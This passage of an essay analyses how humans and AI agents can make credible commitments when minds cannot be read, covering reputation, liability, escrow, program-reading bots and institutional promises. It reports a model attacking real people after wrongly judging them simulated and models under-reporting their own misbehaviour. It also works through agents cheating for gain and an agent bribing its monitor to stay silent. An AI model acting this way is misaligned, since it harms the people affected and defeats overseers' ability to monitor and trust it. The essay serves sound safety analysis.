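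An internal state that restrained cheating would bind the model only if it lasted from the promise until the temptation, and if whoever stood to gain from breaking the promise couldn't remove it. A user could start a new conversation, or describe the situation so that the promise no longer seemed to apply. The developer could retrain the model. Schelling's buyer was bound by his bet because he couldn't cancel it, but an AI agent's owner may be able to remove the state that restrains the agent.

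Studies suggest that the concern current models express only weakly constrains their behavior. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the AISI incident in simulations. The model often attacked people even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. It also often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes such incidents partly to "motivated reasoning". This resembles the reasoning of the man who makes a promise sincerely and later convinces himself that it no longer applies.

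Guilt sometimes leads people to confess, but current models rarely confess. *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gave models a way to report their own misbehavior. On average, they reported about 16% of the cases they should have reported, and none of the most serious ones. The two studies show that a model can describe a harm correctly and still cause it, but neither measured emotion-like states, so such states may still have some influence.

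Even a reliable sign of guilt inside a model could stop being reliable once developers started using it. If they rewarded models for showing the internal pattern, training could produce the pattern without the restraint that guilt brings. It would be better to use the sign only to check finished models, though choosing among many models this way would also select for the sign, but more slowly.

### What can replace mind-reading?

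Repeated dealings can make an unreadable agent reliable if it values future business more than what it would gain by cheating now. Some AI agents have no future business to lose, because they are copies that will be shut down when their task is finished. Developers can change this by judging the whole model on what each copy does. Suppose a copy can gain 30 by cheating, with a 5% chance of discovery, and its customer's future business is worth 10. The expected loss is only 0.5, so the copy cheats. If discovery would also drive away the customers of 1,000 other copies, the expected loss is about 500. But this threat works only if the copy cares about the other copies' business or if selection acts on the model as a whole. It also fails if every copy waits for the same opportunity to cheat, since by then there may be no future business to lose.

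A reputation helps when people can be sure which agent earned it. A company may update a model and keep its name, so customers who trust the new version are relying on the old one's record. An agent that can easily change its name can abandon a bad record. No record protects against the patient egoist described earlier.

Liability gives the people who build or use an agent, rather than the agent itself, an incentive to prevent harm. O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue in *Suspicious Minds* that AI that humans can't monitor undermines accountability. Suppose a company gains 10 by using a careless agent that does 100 worth of damage. If victims can prove their case half the time, the company expects to pay 50 and has reason to be careful. If the agent's reasoning is so obscure that only 5% succeed, the company expects to pay 5 and has no financial reason to be careful. Courts can avoid part of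 this problem by making companies pay for harm regardless of intent, though victims must still trace the harm to the agent. Liability also fails when the damage exceeds what the company owns.

Outside enforcement depends least on what an agent wants. If a third party holds the money until the work is done, a dishonest agent can't take it without doing the work. Restricting which systems an agent can reach works similarly. But somebody has to check whether the work was done properly, and the restrictions must hold against an agent that may be cleverer than their designers. AISI notes that developers typically use one advanced AI agent to monitor another, so the enforcer may be as hard to read as the agent it monitors.

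### When AI agents can read one another and humans can't

Suppose that AI agents can read one another's programs, while humans can neither read the agents nor offer readable code of their own. This could happen in the future, but today's models can't examine each other's weights well enough to prove what another model will do. Smaller programs written by AI agents already come closer to this scenario, since other models can read them fairly well.

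A strict FairBot would defect against humans, because they have no code from which it could prove that they will cooperate. A human who cooperates with it in the standard prisoner's dilemma gets −1, while two FairBots playing each other get 2 each. A program that decides by running its opponent's code couldn't do this with a person either.

Even if humans were predictable, they would need some way of treating honest agents differently from dishonest ones. Suppose an agent could prove that a certain person would cooperate. FairBot would cooperate too, but PrudentBot would also check whether the person would cooperate with a defector. He would, because he can't read programs and so can't base his move on which one he faces. PrudentBot would therefore defect and take the payoff of 3, as it would against any unconditional cooperator.

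Humans who cannot read AI agents can still cooperate with them by moving second, so that their response depends on what the agent has already done. They can pay on delivery, or split a large job into 100 parts and stop after the first bad one. An agent that required proof that its human partner would cooperate before every deal would miss these opportunities, and would do worse than one that accepted good statistical evidence. So selection need not favor agents that insist on proof, as long as humans have something worth trading for.

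Honest agents would also lose from being unreadable to humans. In the opening trust game, the truster walks away if she thinks the chance of honesty is below one third, and then every agent gets 0. An honest agent that she could read would get 2. Humans could therefore select for readable agents by refusing to deal with unreadable ones. But unreadable agents may be more productive. Suppose an honest but unreadable agent would give the truster 9 instead of 2, while a dishonest one would still leave her with −1. If she thought an unreadable agent had more than a 30% chance of being honest, she would prefer it to a readable agent she knew was honest. Competing companies would have the same incentive, which lends some support to the proposal in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that developers regularly publish a few indicators of how readable their models are.

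Humans could also ask an AI agent to read the others for them. But agents that can read one another can also make binding agreements against the people they work for. Suppose a monitor earns 2 for honest work, and the agent it watches could steal 30 if nobody reported it. The agent's program could pay the monitor 10 on condition that the monitor's program stays silent. Human conspirators risk their partners talking or refusing to pay, but readable code would remove both risks. To guard against this, the owner could offer a reward for reporting larger than any bribe the agent could afford, or keep the monitor and the agent from reading each other.

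### Promises that human institutions could prove

Institutions can publish code for some of what they do, even though people can't publish the code for their own decisions. Suppose a company puts money in an account controlled by a program that pays an agent's owner whenever a piece of software passes certain checks. An agent could read that program and prove that it will pay, so even a strict FairBot could cooperate with it. This works for payments and access to computers, which a program can control completely, but not for a promise to be fair, because somebody must later decide what fairness requires.

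Promises that a company can withdraw are harder to rely on. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a dispute about the third version of Anthropic's safety policy. Nathan Calvin objected that the new version dropped the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it could not give enough assurance about risks. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said the change was needed for flexibility and listed expensive things the company had done for safety. Flexibility may be wise when circumstances change quickly, but Schelling argued that a commitment works by removing it. The expensive acts are evidence of what kind of company Anthropic is, but they don't prevent it from acting differently next year.

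A company binds itself more when it gives up control over outside scrutiny. When METR reviewed the risk report, Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, so readers had to trust that it would not use its veto against bad news. Jurkovic and colleagues state that the company made no redactions and that their conclusions did not change. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving six METR staff almost the same access as its own risk assessors, with no veto over the publication of their risk analyses, according to the Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. Cotra wants evaluators to publish the underlying evidence too, so that outsiders can judge the evaluators as well as the company. An AI agent deciding whether to trust the company could read the same evidence.

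The agent would still need a reason to believe that the evidence was genuine. Developers test agents in simulated settings with invented people and companies, and Mythos 5 wrongly concluded that some of the real people it was attacking were invented. An agent that doubts whether people are real can also doubt an account balance or a published contract. Developers could mark real commitments with something they never use in tests, such as a particular cryptographic signature. But an agent could not prove that they had kept to this rule, so it would have to trust them or rely on outside evaluators who had checked.
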